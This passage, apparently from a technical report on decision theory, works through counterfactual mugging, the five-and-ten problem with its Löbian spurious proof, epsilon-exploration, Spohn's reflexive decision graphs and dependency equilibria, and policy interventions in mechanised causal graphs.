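| heads | refuse | $0 | 25% | 50% |
| tails | pay | $10,000 | 25% | 0 |
| tails | refuse | $0 | 25% | 0 |

Before the toss, the average payoff is $4,950 for payers and $0 for refusers. But under the procedure, the agent conditions on what she has observed before she compares acts. Once she has seen heads, both cases with tails have probability zero. Her expected payoff is then −$100 conditional on paying and $0 conditional on refusing. Intervening on the act gives the same figures, so she refuses under both EDT and CDT.

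Intervening on the predisposition instead of the act would have reproduced the benchmark in the three earlier problems, but it makes no difference here. With the coin fixed at heads, a predisposition to pay is still worth −$100. Adding arrows would not help either, because the $10,000 has zero weight in the average. To recover the $4,950, the agent has to evaluate her predisposition while the coin is still uncertain, which amounts to choosing a policy before observing anything.

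A modeller can recognise the problem by a payoff in one branch that depends on what the agent would do in another. If an observation tells the agent which branch it is in, conditioning on that observation removes the other branch's payoff from the calculation.

Before the toss, the same agent would have wanted to commit herself to paying. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov considers a contract that fines her $1,000 if she refuses to pay on heads. Refusing would then cost her more than the $100 payment, so she pays, and the predictor foresees this. If the contract is free and she can sign it before the toss, it is worth $4,950 to a follower of either EDT or CDT who would otherwise refuse. Nesov rules it out by having the agent learn about the game only after the coin has landed. Her goals are the same before and after the toss, and she calculates correctly both times, but she favours a commitment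 to pay beforehand and refusal afterwards.

The disagreement can arise without a supernatural predictor. In a card game that *Embedded Agency* treats as equivalent to the mugging, Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability x that the card is high, and Alice loses x² dollars. If her card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs 25 cents if Bob considers both cards equally likely. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is high, and she loses $1 each time she draws one. She then loses 50 cents on average, compared with 25 cents if she never shows a card. Once she has seen a low card, conditioning and intervening both favour showing it, because the policy of showing low cards loses her money only when she draws a high one.

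One reason to update on heads comes from a commenter on Nesov's post, who imagined a second predictor that gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse the first. If an agent meets the second predictor with probability p and the first otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p. Refusing is better once p exceeds about 33%. An agent who does not update therefore needs probabilities for all the predictors she might have met, including those she now knows are absent. Other commenters replied that the second predictor is far less likely than the first once the first has appeared. But this reply relies on updating on which predictor appeared, while paying the mugger requires the agent not to update on how the coin landed.

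An agent could also reach the benchmark while continuing to update, if the predictor works by running a copy of her. The copy sees heads too, and its answer determines whether the original receives $10,000. Suppose she assigns probability d to being the copy, and would still care about the original's money if she were. Paying is then worth −$100 × (1 − d) + $10,000 × d, which is positive when d is above 1/101 (just under 1%). Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that chooses policies as acting as if it could not tell whether its observation was real or part of a prediction. This calculation assumes the agent really is uncertain about that, so it fails if the predictor uses some other method, such as proving a theorem about her.

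### Five-and-ten and the act with probability zero

The network for the five-and-ten problem has only three variables. The program determines the act, and the act determines the payoff. An agent that knows its program may be able to work out its act, in which case the table for the act contains a one and a zero. Suppose that the agent is certain to take the $5. Its expected payoff conditional on taking the $10 requires

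P(payoff = $10 | act = 10) = P(payoff = $10 and act = 10) / P(act = 10) = 0/0

which is undefined. A standard Bayesian reasoner is especially likely to run into this, because it gives probability 1 to every logical truth. If it knows its own source code, it already knows what the code will output.

Intervention appears to avoid the division by using the row of the payoff table for taking the $10, and the agent gets the right answer if the modeller has written "$10" there. But the agent's probabilities don't constrain that row. Every entry in it gets multiplied by zero, so a network in which taking the $10 yields nothing assigns the same probabilities to everything that will happen. An agent using that network takes the $5. When the agent gives an act probability zero, the act's row in the payoff table therefore has to come from somewhere other than the agent's probabilities.

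The modeller can easily fill in the row because she sees the problem from outside. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that anyone who can imagine putting different agents into a decision problem has already solved most of it by separating the agent from the rest of the world.

People seem able to make this choice without a theory. Someone who knows that she will take the $10 may find it strange to imagine taking the $5, and may even conclude that she would do so only if she were blind. This absurd prediction does no harm because it concerns the worse act, but a formal agent can make an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10.

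### How a valid proof leads to the $5

An agent that reasons by proof instead of probability can reach this result without any mistake in its logic. The example in *Embedded Agency* uses two programs, A for the agent and U for the world:

```
A():  search for a proof of a sentence of the form
      "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y"
      where x and y are each 0, 5 or 10
      if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
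      otherwise, return 10

U():  if A() = 10, return 10
      if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to its own code and the other's by quining, a standard programming technique. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. This is surprising because the world pays whatever the agent takes, so one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10 by default, as it does when the search is short enough.

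The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Take any sentence P, and suppose that a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Then, by Löb's theorem, the system can prove P itself. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P

This is surprising because the assumption seems to express only a harmless trust in proofs. The argument for this result uses a self-referential sentence L, "if L is provable, then P".

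1. Suppose that L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L, it can prove P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
3. The last conclusion is L itself, so the system has just proved L.
4. L is therefore provable, and by step 2, P follows.

Let P be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". To apply Löb's theorem, the system must prove that if P is provable, then P is true.

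1. Suppose that P is provable. A long enough search finds a proof, and since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
2. The world then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not return 10. Since a false statement implies anything, the second half of P is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. The system can establish this by inspecting the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

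*Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 yields nothing, and the proof is valid because the agent takes the $5. More time to think makes the error possible here rather than correcting it. The original Löb's theorem places no limit on proof length, whereas this agent eventually stops searching. Critch (2016) proves a version for reasoners with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*.

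The example is slightly rigged, because finding a proof leads to the $5 and failing to find one leads to the $10. A fairer agent would look for any proof of what its acts yield, starting with the shortest, and take the better act. In this simple world it takes the $10, since the genuine proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, an online post about updateless decision theory (which chooses policies before observing), explains how this can fail. If the world performs a long calculation before paying out the larger amount, the genuine proof has to include that calculation. The spurious proof can leave it out, because it shows that the agent never takes the act that starts the calculation, and so it may be shorter. If the calculation led to $0 instead of $10, the agent might avoid it for the same spurious reason and happen to be right, so a good choice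 doesn't show that the reasoning behind it was sound.

A different order of search can prevent the error. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for a policy that provably leads to it. In five-and-ten, it first looks for a proof that some act yields $10. It could prove that taking the $5 yields $10 only by proving that it doesn't take the $5. But if it found such a proof, it would take the $5, which is a contradiction, so no such proof exists if the formal system is consistent. The agent then proves that taking the $10 yields $10, and takes it.

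This protection applies only when the agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein also apply the method to a program that always outputs "low", where the options high, medium and low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. The method can pick "medium" as the program's best option, because the supposition that the program outputs "medium" is false and therefore implies anything, including a payoff of 3. The method also needs an unlimited search, and it may find no suitable proof if outcomes are random or if other agents are searching for proofs about this agent.

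### Forced exploration and its cost

Another repair, epsilon-exploration, keeps every act's probability above zero by having the agent choose at random on a small fraction of occasions, called epsilon. If the agent faces the problem repeatedly, it sometimes takes the $10, sees that it receives $10, and corrects its belief. With epsilon at 2% and the random choices split evenly, it still takes the $5 about once in every hundred rounds, at an average cost of 5 cents a round. Without exploration, ordinary doubt about its hardware is not enough, as the cosmic-ray example showed, and an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the spurious proof for the case where it does.

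The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. *Embedded Agency* suggests that an agent should take a different action if it becomes too sure which one it will take.

Exploration works well for five-and-ten, where nobody else is predicting the agent, if there are enough rounds. It runs into difficulty when someone predicts the agent's usual behaviour but not its exploration. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read her source code. A rare, random theft might benefit her, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may see no point in punishing an anomaly, but she wouldn't get the job if she stole regularly. Exploration shows her what happens when she steals unexpectedly, but to decide whether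 to steal regularly, she needs to know what happens when the interviewer expects it.

The same thing happens in the other problems. Suppose Newcomb's predictor foresees an agent's usual choice with 99% accuracy and ignores its exploration. If the agent usually one-boxes, it averages $990,000, and $991,000 when it occasionally explores by two-boxing. If it usually two-boxes, it averages $11,000, and $10,000 when it explores by one-boxing. Two-boxing averages $1,000 more either way, so the agent learns to two-box and averages $11,000 from then on. Exploration measures the effect of an intervention, as does the randomised experiment that MacDermott and colleagues describe.

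Twins that explore independently learn to defect for the same reason. In Death in Damascus, an agent that usually stays discovers that unexpected trips to Aleppo save its life. Once it flees regularly, Death goes to Aleppo instead, and staying unexpectedly begins to look better. In counterfactual mugging, each exploratory payment on heads loses $100, while the $10,000 on tails depends on what the agent usually does, so exploration teaches it to refuse.

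## Reflexive decision graphs: the decision as a cause of the prediction

Random exploration fails against a predictor because a random act has no connection with the prediction. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to keep the connection between act and prediction within causal decision theory by treating the decision and the act as separate events. The act comes after the prediction and can't affect it, but the decision may come earlier and help to cause it. Spohn concludes that a causal decision theorist should take one box.

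Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but in *Dependency Equilibria and the Causal Structure of Decision and Game Situations* (2003) he gives one reason for doubting it. When Newcomb's problem is repeated daily for a hundred days, a two-boxer expects to take both boxes on the last day whatever happened before, so she has no reason to take only one the day before, and the same argument applies to every earlier day. If the predictor never errs, she ends up with $100,000, while a one-boxer ends up with $100 million.

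### Acts, occurrences and decisions

A reflexive decision graph has three kinds of node. An act node represents something the agent controls directly, such as how many boxes she takes. An occurrence node represents anything else that happens, such as the prediction or the payoff. A decision node represents the agent's state of mind when she decides what to do, including her beliefs, desires and the intention they lead to.

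Spohn motivates the third kind of node by asking what an agent can make her acts depend on. Someone who has lost his glasses would do best to look in the office if they are in the office and in the fridge if they are in the fridge. He can't carry out this plan, because he doesn't know where they are. But an agent does know her own state of mind, so she can always make her act depend on that. Anything else that influences the act, such as a letter she has read, does so by changing her state of mind first. The graph therefore has to meet two conditions:

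- Each act has exactly one decision node as a parent, and no other parents.
- Each decision node has at least one act among its effects.

The first condition is compatible with people changing their minds, because the graph represents the agent's own view at the time. If she plans to decide again later, then from her point of view she hasn't decided yet. The conditions also allow one decision to govern several acts, to come long before them, and to have effects that don't pass through any act. For example, people often detect each other's intentions from a face or a gesture. Spohn acknowledges that his whole argument depends on such side effects.

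He adds a self-knowledge condition from Ellery Eells. When the agent makes her first decision, she knows which decision situation she is in, so P(δ₀) = 1, where δ₀ is that situation. The model describes her beliefs at that moment, so it leaves out whatever she learns afterwards.

### The toxin puzzle

Gregory Kavka published the toxin puzzle in 1983. A scientist offers the agent $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that she intends to drink a glass of toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make her feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. Whether she actually drinks it makes no difference to the reward. She would gladly be ill for $10,000, but by noon the scan will be over and she will have no reason to drink. Since she knows this now, it seems she can't form the intention.

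Two reflexive graphs are possible, depending on when she decides:

```
Decision at noon tomorrow:     decision → drink → illness
                               scan → reward

Decision before midnight:      decision → drink → illness
                               decision → scan → reward
```

In the first graph, her decision affects only whether she drinks, so she abstains. In the second, it also affects the scan, so deciding to drink brings her $10,000 and a few hours of illness. She therefore decides to drink, and does so at noon.

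In an imaginary dialogue, Spohn raises the objection that at noon she could still change her mind and would be better off if she did. He answers that she can reconsider, but that a decision includes the intention not to reconsider, and without that intention she would have failed the scan. He grants that sticking to a decision takes strength. Newcomb's problem requires very little, and the toxin puzzle requires some courage. Ulysses could not have resisted the Sirens by willpower, so he was right to have himself tied to the mast.

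Edward McClennen distinguished between sophisticated choosers, who predict what they will want later and plan around it, and resolute choosers, who make a plan and keep to it. In a reflexive graph, both follow the same decision rule but differ in where the decision node is.

### Removing the decision node

To compare acts, Spohn converts the reflexive graph into an ordinary one that contains only acts and occurrences. He calls this graph the truncated reduction of the reflexive graph. The procedure has six steps.

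1. Remove the first decision node and every arrow that touches it.
2. Draw an arrow from each of its former parents to each of its former effects. (The decision in the toxin puzzle has no parents in the graph.)
3. Draw an arrow from each act it governed to each of its other effects. In the toxin puzzle, this arrow runs from the drink to the scan, although the scan comes twelve hours earlier.
4. Delete every arrow into those acts.
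5. Drop the agent's certainty about her decision situation, along with any probabilities for her acts that follow from it. Keep a separate probability distribution pₐ over the occurrences for each act a.
6. Choose the act with the highest value of Σ_w pₐ(w) · u(a, w), where w ranges over the ways the occurrences could turn out.

The arrow from the drink to the scan is there because the graph leaves out their common cause, the decision. It does not represent backward causation. Leaving a common cause out of any causal graph can produce such an arrow. If the modeller leaves the season out of the sidewalk network, for example, the rain and the sprinkler are still correlated, so the smaller network needs an arrow between them. An arrow in a reduced graph can therefore mean either that one variable causes the other or that they share a cause the graph no longer shows.

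But the direction of the new arrow matters. When a common cause is left out, the usual rule is to draw the arrow from the earlier variable to the later one. Here it would run from the scan to the drink, step 4 would delete it, and the agent would abstain. Spohn reverses it because he thinks the date of the scan should be irrelevant. If the scientist detected the same intention a day later, even the usual rule would give an arrow from the drink to the scan, which step 4 would not delete.

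This argument shows that early and late side effects should be treated alike, but deleting both arrows would also achieve that. A traditional causal theorist would delete them, because drinking affects neither scan. Spohn's reason for keeping them must be that the agent chooses what to decide as well as what to do. If the act always follows the decision, his procedure gives the same values as an intervention on the decision node.

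### Newcomb's problem and what lies behind the decision

In Spohn's graph for Newcomb's problem, the decision affects both the act and the prediction, which together determine the payoff. The prediction has a 1% chance of not matching the decision. Removing the decision node produces a graph with an arrow from the act to the prediction. In this graph, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent takes one box.

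This graph has the same arrows as the ordinary network with a predisposition. However, the prediction can vary with the act under the truncated reduction, but not under an intervention on the act.

Eells drew a different reflexive graph in 1982. An unknown cause X affects both the prediction and the decision, and the decision affects only the act. The agent's self-knowledge then leads her to take both boxes, as in his defence of EDT. The truncated reduction also recommends two-boxing. The decision has no side effects, so step 3 adds nothing, and step 4 deletes the arrow from X to the act. The chance q that the opaque box is full is then the same for both acts, so two-boxing is better by $1,000.

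A smoking example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Someone who has the desire may as well smoke, because abstaining would not remove the gene. Now suppose that the desire itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. Someone who can choose what she desires should then choose not to desire smoking, and so should not smoke. Smokers get cancer more often in both cases, but Spohn's advice differs because the desire, which the agent can choose, causes cancer only in the second.

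The correct graph for Newcomb's problem therefore depends on how the predictor works. Spohn's graph is correct if the predictor scans the agent's brain after she has made up her mind, and Eells's is correct if the predictor reads her genes. Spohn thinks a predictor is more likely to observe the effects of someone's rationality than its causes. But he admits that the story doesn't settle which the predictor observes, and claims only that an agent may reasonably use his graph.

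### The twins and dependency equilibria

Unlike a Newcomb predictor, each twin has interests of her own and is making a choice. Game theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing her act while the other's stays the same. The twins' only Nash equilibrium is joint defection. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a shared random device recommends an act to each player, but the twins still both defect, because a player who considers disobeying also holds the other's act fixed.

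Spohn drops this assumption. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' acts have a joint probability distribution P. Every act a that a player performs with positive probability must be at least as good, conditional on performing it, as any alternative a′:

Σ_b P(b | a) · u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b P(b | a′) · u(a′, b)

Here b is the other player's act. If a′ has probability zero, the right-hand side is undefined. Spohn therefore considers a sequence of distributions that converges to P, each giving every pair of acts positive probability, and requires the inequality to hold in the limit.

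He proves that a pair of definite acts is a dependency equilibrium whenever both players like it at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. Joint cooperation qualifies because it gives each twin 0, while joint defection, the Nash equilibrium, gives each −9. To check this, suppose that both cooperate with probability 1 − ε, that both defect with a probability close to ε, and that mismatches are far rarer than joint defection. As ε shrinks, each twin's expected payoff approaches 0 conditional on cooperating and −9 conditional on defecting.

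Joint defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one. The twins' payoffs also allow a range of mixed equilibria. If each twin cooperates with probability c, they are in equilibrium when one twin's cooperation raises the probability of the other's by exactly 0.1, and each loses 9(1 − c) on average. Joint cooperation is the best of these equilibria for both players, but the definition allows the others too.

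Suppose two exact copies always defect. Whether defection is an equilibrium depends on what the other copy would do if one cooperated, even though neither ever does. If the other would still defect, cooperating is worth −10 and defection is an equilibrium. If the other would also cooperate, as a copy of the same deterministic program would, cooperating is worth 0 and defection is not an equilibrium. The idea that people in the same situation act alike is known as the mirror principle. Spohn considers it too quick as an argument for cooperation because it provides neither a causal explanation nor a theory of rational choice.

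His causal explanation joins the two players' decision nodes with a double arrow. He treats each decision as taking time, so the players can influence each other while they make up their minds. This does not suit twins in separate rooms. A model built here from his definitions does suit them. In it, a single decision, made before the copying, causes both acts. From either copy's point of view, the other's act is a side effect of that decision. The reduction has an arrow from her act to her twin's, and cooperating is worth 0 and defecting −9. If each copy instead decides in her own room, the graph has Eells's form, with the program in place of X, and each copy defects.

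In the dialogue, Spohn's imaginary opponent asks why a player should not break the connection between the players' decisions and defect. Spohn calls this the hardest question. An agent who abandons an early decision about the toxin loses the reward herself, but a player who defects seems to harm only the other player. Spohn replies only that players may represent their decisions as connected, and does not claim that cooperation is the only rational choice.

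Spohn's *Dependency Equilibria* (2007) presents the concept separately, again as a way to make cooperation rational in a one-shot dilemma. A later paper of the same title, by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, keeps the players' choices causally independent and lets only their beliefs be entangled, so each player can treat her own choice as informative about the other's. This describes the twins better than a double arrow does, but it does not explain where the correlation comes from.

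### Death in Damascus

Spohn did not discuss Death in Damascus or the three problems that follow, so this report constructs these models too. Suppose that the agent's decision affects both her act and Death's destination. The reduced graph then has an arrow from the act to the destination. Staying is worth $0 and fleeing −$1, so she stays. The calculation doesn't use her probability for her own act, so she does not waver between the cities.

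The same graph gives the right choice in both variants where CDT chooses badly. The agent buys the coin that Death can't predict, because buying it is worth $499 and choosing a city directly is worth nothing. She also climbs Mount Olympus, because dying there is worth $500.

In the original story, however, Death has already made his prediction when he warns her. If she decides only after the warning, the graph must have Eells's form, which then conflicts with the problem. By the self-knowledge condition, she is certain of her decision situation. If staying is the only best act in that situation, she is certain that she will stay, and therefore that Death is in Damascus. But then staying is not best. Fleeing leads to the same contradiction.

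The one remaining possibility is that Death is in Damascus with probability 0.5005, which makes both acts equally good, so her state of mind doesn't determine her act. But the decision is an act's only parent, so Death couldn't predict the act from anything else and would be right only about half the time. The graph therefore can't contain both a perfect predictor and a late decision.

### Decisions before the letter and before the toss

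In XOR blackmail, the agent seems to decide after reading the letter. If the decision also causes the prediction, the arrows form a cycle from the decision to the prediction, to the letter, and back to the decision. Causal graphs don't allow cycles, so the modeller has to remove one of these arrows.

One option is to keep the late decision and add an unknown cause of the prediction, as Eells does. The termites don't depend on the decision, so refusing saves $1,000.

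The other option is to place the decision before the letter, so that it settles how the agent will respond if a letter comes. Spohn's first condition rules out the ordinary network's arrow from the letter to the act. The act node therefore has to represent the response, with the values "pay if asked" and "refuse if asked", and a separate occurrence node records whether the agent pays. The decision affects the response and the prediction, the prediction and the termites affect the letter, and the letter and the response determine the payment.

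After the reduction, the response has an arrow to the prediction. Both responses then have their benchmark values, so the agent refuses.

Spohn's procedure does not condition on the letter, because the model describes the agent's beliefs at the time of her first decision, when no letter has come. It would be a mistake to combine this early graph with what she knows later. If she conditioned on the letter, her response would again be evidence about the termites, and she would pay, as EDT recommends.

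In counterfactual mugging, placing the decision after the coin toss creates no cycle, but it gives the agent no reason to pay. She decides after seeing heads, when paying can only lose her $100. On tails, nobody asks her for money, so she makes no decision that could affect the $10,000. If the decision comes before the toss, the response node again has an arrow to the prediction. "Pay if asked" then has its benchmark value of $4,950, so she pays on heads. However, this requires her to decide before the toss, and in Nesov's version she hears about the game only afterwards.

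### Five-and-ten without probabilities for acts

The five-and-ten problem has no predictor, so the timing of the decision makes no difference. Step 5 of the reduction is the relevant part. Spohn has held since 1977 that the model an agent uses to choose should contain no probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. She may predict what she will do, but only as a consequence of her choice. Isaac Levi defended the same principle under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

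According to the online post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem*, this principle rules out any reflexive decision theory. Spohn now avoids the conflict by using two models. The full reflexive model assigns a probability to everything, including the agent's acts. The agent chooses using the reduced model, which omits the probabilities of the acts under consideration.

For five-and-ten, this means that the probability of getting $10 after taking the $10 is a separate entry, p₁₀(payoff = $10). The agent doesn't compute it by dividing by the probability that it takes the $10, so it never has to evaluate 0/0. If the entry is 1, the agent takes the $10. It can't argue that it will take the $5 and that any claim about taking the $10 is therefore true, because it can't use a prediction of its own action as a premise.

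But the principle doesn't determine the entry. Spohn notes that self-knowledge gives the rejected acts probability zero in the full model, which again leaves probabilities conditional on those acts undefined. He suggests the same remedies as for dependency equilibria, either approaching zero through small positive probabilities or taking conditional probabilities as basic. Neither remedy rules out a bad belief. An agent that expects to get nothing when it occasionally takes the $10 still expects nothing as those occasions become rarer.

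The agent that searches for proofs needs a different restriction because it uses no probabilities. Gaifman (1999), in *Self-Reference and the Acyclicity of Rational Choice*, proposes one by analogy with the logic of truth, where sentences about their own truth produce paradoxes such as "this sentence is false". His principle of acyclicity blocks paradoxical reasoning in which a choice refers to itself. It would exclude a proof that relies on the agent's own output. To apply it, a program would have to recognise such proofs even when the reliance is indirect, as it is in the proof obtained from Löb's theorem.

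### Having decided without thinking about it

| Problem | Early decision | Late decision | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one-box | two-box | one-box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | cooperate | defect | cooperate |
| Death in Damascus | stay | no consistent model | stay |
| XOR blackmail | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Counterfactual mugging | pay | refuse | pay |
| Five-and-ten problem | take the $10 | take the $10 | take the $10 |

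The five-and-ten row assumes that the agent's entry for taking the $10 is correct. In four of the other problems, reflexive graphs reach the benchmark only if the agent decided early. The scientist in the toxin puzzle asks for an early decision, but an agent in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the boxes when she is standing in front of them. Spohn suggests that she was committed to one-boxing all along and finds this out by thinking about it. He concedes that it sounds strange to have decided something one has never considered, and that this may be the weak part of his account.

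He defends it by comparing decisions with beliefs. Most people believe there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having considered the question. Similarly, someone who thinks about what to do often finds that her mind is already made up.

The comparison is hard to reconcile with the self-knowledge condition. Someone can have a belief about polar bears without being aware of it, but the agent is supposed to know her decision situation when she makes her first decision. If she has never heard of the game, she doesn't know, in any ordinary sense, that she is deciding about it. Spohn could reply that she can have this knowledge without reflecting, too. But then it is hard to see how her decision differs from the predisposition in the ordinary network, and a causal theorist will again say that she can't choose a predisposition she already has.

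A second defence, in the dialogue, explains how the predictor could know what she will choose. He has had many chances to observe that she is rational, so he infers that she will act rationally with the boxes too. This justifies predicting one-boxing only if one-boxing is the rational choice, which the graph was meant to establish. A convinced two-boxer would have seemed equally consistent to him, and he would have left the box empty.

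Spohn also argues that an agent can choose when to decide, and should decide early because it pays more. In the toxin puzzle, she has that choice on the afternoon before the toxin, when midnight and noon are both still to come. Once she is standing in front of Newcomb's boxes, she can no longer decide early. If she finds that she has made no earlier commitment, the late graph applies, under which she should two-box.

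The early decision is easier to accept for a computer program, because writing the code settles its response to the boxes. But the programmer may not have made a decision about boxes either. Before the prediction, there was a rule that covers this case among many others, and mechanised causal graphs give that rule its own node.

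## Mechanised causal graphs: the policy as a variable

In an ordinary causal network, each variable has a probability table, but the tables are not part of the graph, so no arrow can show that something depends on a table. Newcomb's predictor responds to one of these tables, the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what she sees. MacDermott and colleagues therefore represent each table as a variable in the graph.

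Mechanised causal graphs have two levels. The object-level variables include the act, the prediction and the payoff. Each has exactly one mechanism-level variable as a parent, and the value of this mechanism determines the object-level variable's probability distribution given its other parents. The mechanism of the act is the agent's decision rule. All six problems have only one decision, so this rule is the agent's policy.

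The graph for Newcomb's problem, leaving out the mechanism of the payoff, is

```
policy → act → payoff
policy → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff
```

The policy replaces the predisposition in the ordinary network. If the policy is to one-box, the prediction mechanism is a table that gives "one-box" a probability of 99%. If the policy is to two-box, that probability is 1%. A policy has a separate entry for each observation, so the graph can represent a predictor whose prediction depends only on what the agent would do on receiving a letter.

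Game theory also uses arrows between mechanisms, which usually run into the decision rules. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) uses them to represent a player choosing her rule in response to the payoffs and the other players' rules. In Newcomb's problem, the arrow runs from the agent's rule to the predictor's. If the agent also chose her rule in response to the predictor's, the two arrows would form a cycle, which MacDermott and colleagues' definition does not allow. Their graph represents what follows from having a policy but not how the agent arrived at it.

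### Three queries on one graph

Let D be the act, O what the agent has observed, Π her policy and U the payoff. The three main theories then calculate different averages from the same graph:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, O = o]
- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), O = o]
- FDT: E[U | do(Π = π)]

The first two work as they did in the ordinary network. In Newcomb's problem, intervening on the policy changes both the act and the prediction.

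The third formula leaves out the observation because it only determines which entry of her policy the agent follows. Yudkowsky and Soares give the decision function's output a separate node for each possible observation, and the agent sets the node for the observation she receives. MacDermott and colleagues simplify this by setting the whole policy at once.

An agent can also condition on her policy instead of intervening on it, which MacDermott and colleagues call updateless EDT. In XOR blackmail, this corrects the reversal that Everitt and colleagues' definition produced by conditioning on histories consistent with a policy. Having the policy "pay if a letter comes" is not evidence about termites, so updateless EDT recommends refusing. MacDermott and colleagues think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, since it needs only observed correlations and seems to differ from FDT only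 in disputed cases such as the smoking gene. But it can't evaluate a policy that the agent is certain she doesn't have.

### What an intervention on a twin's policy changes

Suppose that the twins' shared source code compiles into a policy for each copy. MacDermott and colleagues draw two graphs for this case:

```
Physical:  source code → agent's policy → agent's act
           source code → twin's policy → twin's act

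Logical:   agent's policy → agent's act
           agent's policy → twin's policy → twin's act
```

In the physical graph, changing the agent's policy means altering the result of one compilation, for example by overwriting a file on one machine. Her twin is unaffected, so defecting is better by 1, as it is under an intervention on the act. In the logical graph, changing her policy means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so cooperating yields 0 and defecting yields −9.

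Both graphs can assign the same probabilities to everything the twins might do, so watching them play would not show which graph to use. A causal model has to specify how to measure each variable and how to intervene on it. This is usually obvious for a box or a letter, but "the agent's policy" could mean one compiled file or what the code compiles into anywhere, and the recommendation depends on which meaning the modeller chooses. In the logical graph, the direction of the arrow between the policies also depends on which twin is modelling the game. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because each graph represents one agent's point of view.

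Choosing a policy instead of an act is therefore not enough to make the twins cooperate. An agent who follows updateless CDT, which intervenes on the policy in the physical graph, still defects against her twin, although she one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because the prediction is a physical effect of her policy. If the predictor had studied only another machine running the same code, the physical graph would have the same form as the twins' graph, and she would two-box.

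A more detailed graph can show which parts of the world a logical intervention would change. One can draw a program's run as a causal graph of its intermediate steps, with a copy of the same subgraph wherever the program calls the same function. For example, a program might calculate the factorial f(n) as n × f(n − 1), starting from f(0) = 1. The graph for f(5) contains similar subgraphs for f(4), f(3) and so on. If an intervention set the output of f(3) to 11 instead of 6, f(4) would be 44 and f(5) would be 220. This involves no contradiction, because the intervention changes one step of one run and doesn't change the rules of arithmetic.

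The graph for the twins contains the same subgraph twice. Changing one occurrence is a physical intervention, and changing the pattern that both occurrences follow is a logical one. The modeller still has to choose which intervention to use. Repeated subgraphs also don't cover a predictor who proves a theorem about the agent's program, because his reasoning need not match any of the steps her program runs.

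### Five problems where the policy query gives the benchmark

Intervening on the policy gives the same average payoff as the benchmark whenever the graph includes everything that responds to the policy. The graph for Newcomb's problem and the logical graph for the twins both meet this condition.

MacDermott and colleagues don't model the other four problems, so this report applies their definitions to graph them. In Death in Damascus, the policy affects the mechanism for Death's destination. Under the query, staying is the best choice whatever the agent forecasts about her own choice.

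In XOR blackmail, the policy affects the letter but not the termites, so the query recommends refusing. CDT also recommends refusing, but it differs on what would have happened if the agent had paid. Suppose that she has termites, receives the letter and refuses. If we intervene on her act so that she pays, she still has both the letter and the termites, which means a perfect predictor has made a mistake. If we instead intervene on her policy so that she is a payer, the predictor does not send the letter. Yudkowsky and Soares think the impossible mistake shows what goes wrong with CDT in other problems.

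In the five-and-ten problem, only the act depends on the policy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes that FDT behaves just like CDT in all such cases. Taking the $10 is worth $10 if the payoff mechanism is correct. The policy has no arrow to this mechanism, so changing the policy can't change what taking the $10 is worth.

### Counterfactual mugging in full

In the graph for counterfactual mugging, the policy again replaces the predisposition:

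```
coin → request → act
policy → act
policy → prediction mechanism → prediction
coin, prediction, act → payoff
```

Suppose that the coin has landed heads and the predictor has asked for $100. The policy query then has four steps.

1. Set the policy to "pay if asked". The predictor is perfect, so he predicts payment.
2. Leave the coin at one half, although the agent has seen heads. The policy then has its benchmark value of $4,950.
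3. Set the policy to "refuse if asked". This policy is worth $0.
4. Choose the first policy and look up its entry for a request. She pays.

This differs from CDT in two ways, and MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent needs both changes to act as it would have committed itself to act. The table below applies each change separately.

| Query | Coin fixed at heads | Coin left at one half |
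|---|---|---|
| Intervene on the act | refusing is better by $100 | refusing is better by $50 |
| Intervene on the policy | refusing is better by $100 | paying is better by $4,950 |

The calculation in the top right cell includes the $10,000 again, but the prediction doesn't depend on the act, so the expected value of the $10,000 is the same whether she pays or refuses. The remaining $50 difference is half of the $100 she would pay on heads. The recommendation to pay in the bottom right cell doesn't require a perfect predictor. If he is right with probability r about both payers and refusers, paying is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000(1 − r) dollars, so paying is better whenever r is above 50.5%.

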